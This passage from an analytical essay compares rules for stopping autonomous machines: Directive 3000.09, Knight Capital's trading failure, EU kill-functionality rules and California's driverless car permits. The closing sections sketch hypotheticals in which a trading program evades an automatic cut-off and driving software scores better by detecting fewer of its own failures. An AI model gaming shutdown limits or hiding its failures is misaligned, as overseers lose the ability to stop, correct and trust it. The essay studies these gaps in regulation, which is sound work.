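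Knight did have a limit that could have helped. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in all. If they grew at a steady rate, they grew by:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

A working limit would have stopped the program within the first second, long before anyone could have understood what was happening. The directive's time limit also takes effect without human attention, though commanders set its length.

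Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it lost in the failure. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule does not mention disconnecting a program, but the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule's general duty to have reasonable controls, partly because technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also faulted the firm for having no written requirement to retest the old routine in 2005. The rule's "reasonably designed" controls are about as vague as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the SEC, as an outside regulator, could decide what the rule required and fine a company for falling short, whereas the Pentagon interprets its own directive.

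### What the EU's "kill functionality" cancels

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) directly regulates trading programs, and distinguishes those that decide what to buy or sell from those that work out how to carry out a decision already made. Its sign-off rules and most of its testing rules do not apply to programs whose trades a person has to carry out. This is similar to the directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

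Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" in an emergency, on every exchange or other venue it is connected to. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, calls this ability essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

The kill functionality in Article 12 lets a firm cancel orders that haven't yet become trades, but it doesn't stop the program that sent them. If a program has sent 1,000 orders and 700 have become trades, the firm can cancel the other 300. It is still bound by the 700 trades, and the program can send another order a moment later unless somebody switches it off. At Knight, where millions of orders had become trades, cancelling the rest would not have reversed the positions the firm had already taken on.

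Other articles require firms to have arrangements for shutting down the program itself "without creating disorderly trading conditions". Soares and colleagues raised much the same difficulty about shutting down an agent halfway through a construction job. The regulation makes the firm plan for this problem and state how it will manage any remaining orders and positions, though it doesn't solve the problem in general.

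The regulation also requires an automatic cut-off that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This resembles the directive's time limit, except that the EU limit is set in repetitions instead of minutes, and the system must stop, without the option of requesting human input instead.

Several other requirements read almost like a response to Knight:

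- Firms must be able to tell which program and which trader sent each order. Knight's staff couldn't quickly find out where the shares in the account were coming from.
- Monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.
- Compliance staff must always be able to reach somebody who can use the kill functionality, if they can't use it themselves.
- Every year, firms must test whether their systems and emergency controls can withstand twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months.

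A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), gives trading venues their own kill functionality. They must use it when a firm asks because it is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Because the venue controls this second switch and runs it on separate computers, a faulty program at the firm can't disable it. This is more protection than Directive 3000.09 requires for any weapon's off switch.

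### California's driverless cars

A California rule that took effect on 1 April 2018 first let companies test cars with no driver inside, according to the California Code of Regulations. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), require a permit before any test on a public road. The company must first have tested the car in controlled conditions that resemble the roads, speeds and weather it will encounter.

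California's rules require a driverless car to have a communication link to a remote operator. The link reports the car's location and status and lets the operator talk to passengers if something goes wrong, and the company must monitor it continuously. The operator "may also have the ability" to drive the car or bring it to a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state such as parking at the roadside, but the rules don't require this. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), however, describes a remote operator who is able to do these things.

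The company must certify that its technology meets level 4 or 5 of a standard scale for driving automation, and at those levels the car reaches a safe state by itself when its system fails. This protects people when the car detects a problem, but it is less useful when the car drives the wrong way without detecting an error.

The rules for cars with a test driver are stricter on this point, because the driver must be able to take over at any time. Once there is no driver in the car, the rules no longer require somebody who could intervene. Similarly, the directive requires an override only for supervised weapons.

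California also requires companies to write a plan for police and firefighters that explains how to recognise when a car is driving itself, how to disengage that mode if possible, and how to "ensure that the autonomous mode has actually been deactivated". Rules rarely treat pressing the switch and confirming that the machine has stopped as separate steps, and the weapons and trading rules mostly leave out the second.

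The rules are weaker on changes. A company must file a revised application before it enables the car to operate at a different level of automation, on a different type of road or in a new area, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The list doesn't include new driving software, so a company could apparently replace the program that plans the car's movements without filing a revised application.

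But the department can suspend a permit, immediately if safety requires it. The company must then stop all testing until the department is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem.

### The European Parliament's recommendation

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament summary page, *Civil law rules on robotics*). Members also proposed a voluntary code of conduct that would recommend designers fit robots with "kill" switches for emergencies (Robohub, *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*).

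None of this was binding, so a manufacturer could have ignored the advice about kill switches without breaking any rule. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a law, and SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, an article for technology lawyers, described the proposed charter as "soft law". The resolution has the widest scope of the five texts because it covers robots in general, but it fails the first criterion and therefore can't require anything under the other four.

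### How the directive ranks

| Rule | Binding force | Machine that chooses | Required means of stopping | Approval before use | Retesting after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Binds the Pentagon only | Weapons that can select targets | Deactivation procedures; an override during attacks for supervised weapons only | Three senior officials, twice, for some weapons; ordinary approval for the rest | After any change |
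| US market access rule (2010) | Law, with fines | Any order, from a person or a program | Automatic rejection of orders over set limits | None | Annual review of controls |
| EU algorithmic trading rules (2017) | Law | Programs that choose or carry out trades | Kill functionality, shutdown arrangements and an automatic cut-off | A person chosen by the firm's managers | After substantial changes |
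| California driverless testing rules (2018) | State law | Cars that drive themselves | The car's own fallback; remote stopping is optional | State permit | Revised application for some changes, but not for new software |
| European Parliament resolution (2017) | None | Robots in general | Recommended only | None required | None required |

After the directive, the EU trading rules come closest to a rule on controlling autonomous agents. The directive covers decisions with higher stakes, because a mistaken attack can kill people and a mistaken trade mostly costs money. Its approval process is also stricter, with two rounds of senior review. The difference on retesting is smaller. The Department of Defense requires tests after "any further changes", while a European firm must retest only after substantial changes and can argue about which changes count. Knight's loss began with one missed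 server and a counter moved seven years earlier, neither of which would have looked substantial at the time.

The EU rules are stronger on binding force and on stopping the machine. With one point for each criterion, the directive leads three to two. If stopping counts double, the two tie, and if it counts triple, the EU rules lead four to three. They also tie if "any" and "substantial" changes are similar enough that neither leads on retesting.

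The directive also beats California's rules on three of the five criteria: the machine's choice, retesting and, more doubtfully, stopping. On stopping, it requires every weapon to have deactivation procedures, while California leaves remote stopping optional. California does better on binding force and on approval, because its permits come from a body that doesn't build or operate the cars, whereas the Pentagon's reviewers, however senior, approve their own department's weapons. The US market access rule is further behind, since it requires no approval and doesn't single out machines.

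The directive is the closest of these five rules only if the seriousness of a machine's decisions counts for more than people's power to stop it. Corrigibility is largely about stopping and correcting a machine, which is a good reason to give the power to stop it more weight. The EU trading rules are then closer overall, though the directive is still the closest rule for machines that use force.

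### The same vocabulary is missing

The binding provisions on trading and driverless cars contain no terms from alignment research, though a word search would produce some false hits. The EU regulation calls for record-keeping periods "aligned" with those in another law and requires an IT strategy with "defined objectives". The California rules mention "agents", meaning people who act for the manufacturer.

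Neither the European Commission's rules nor the 2012 directive directs anyone to ask what a system might gain by avoiding being stopped. Suppose a trading program learns by trial and error, with profit as its reward, and the automatic cut-off disables it for the day after 500 repeated executions worth $1 each. If it reaches the limit, it earns $500. If it makes 499 trades with one strategy and then 499 with a nearly identical one, it earns $998, and no member of staff has to decide whether to turn it back on. The Commission does require testing methods to ensure that a program "does not behave in an unintended manner", which would cover this result.

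Regulators also wrote these rules for autonomous software or machines without using the vocabulary of corrigibility. The US market access rule came out in 2010, before the word existed. The European Commission adopted its trading rules in July 2016, and California's driverless rules followed in 2018. Unlike the directive, both came out after the corrigibility paper had been in print for at least a year, so their drafters could have known the word, though they may not have read the paper.

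A defender of the regulated-object explanation can object that none of these machines had an incentive to avoid shutdown either. This is plainly right about SMARS, whose program took no account of the technicians trying to fix it. It kept trading because it had lost its counter, and the technicians made the problem worse because they misunderstood the fault.

The objection is somewhat weaker for cars, which had more agency than Phalanx. California's definition of the driving task includes "maneuver planning" but excludes choosing the destination, so a person sets the goal and the car works out how to reach it. But a car can plan a lane change without representing the possibility that somebody will switch it off, and there is no sign that the cars of 2018 represented it.

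Yet California's own rules could lead to such an incentive. Companies must report every year on "disengagements", including times when a test driver has to take over for safety or the system detects its own failure. A company that wanted a better report might train its software with a penalty for each disengagement. The software could then score higher by driving more safely or by detecting fewer of its own failures. Missing those failures would make the car harder to correct, but it would appear as an improvement in the annual report.
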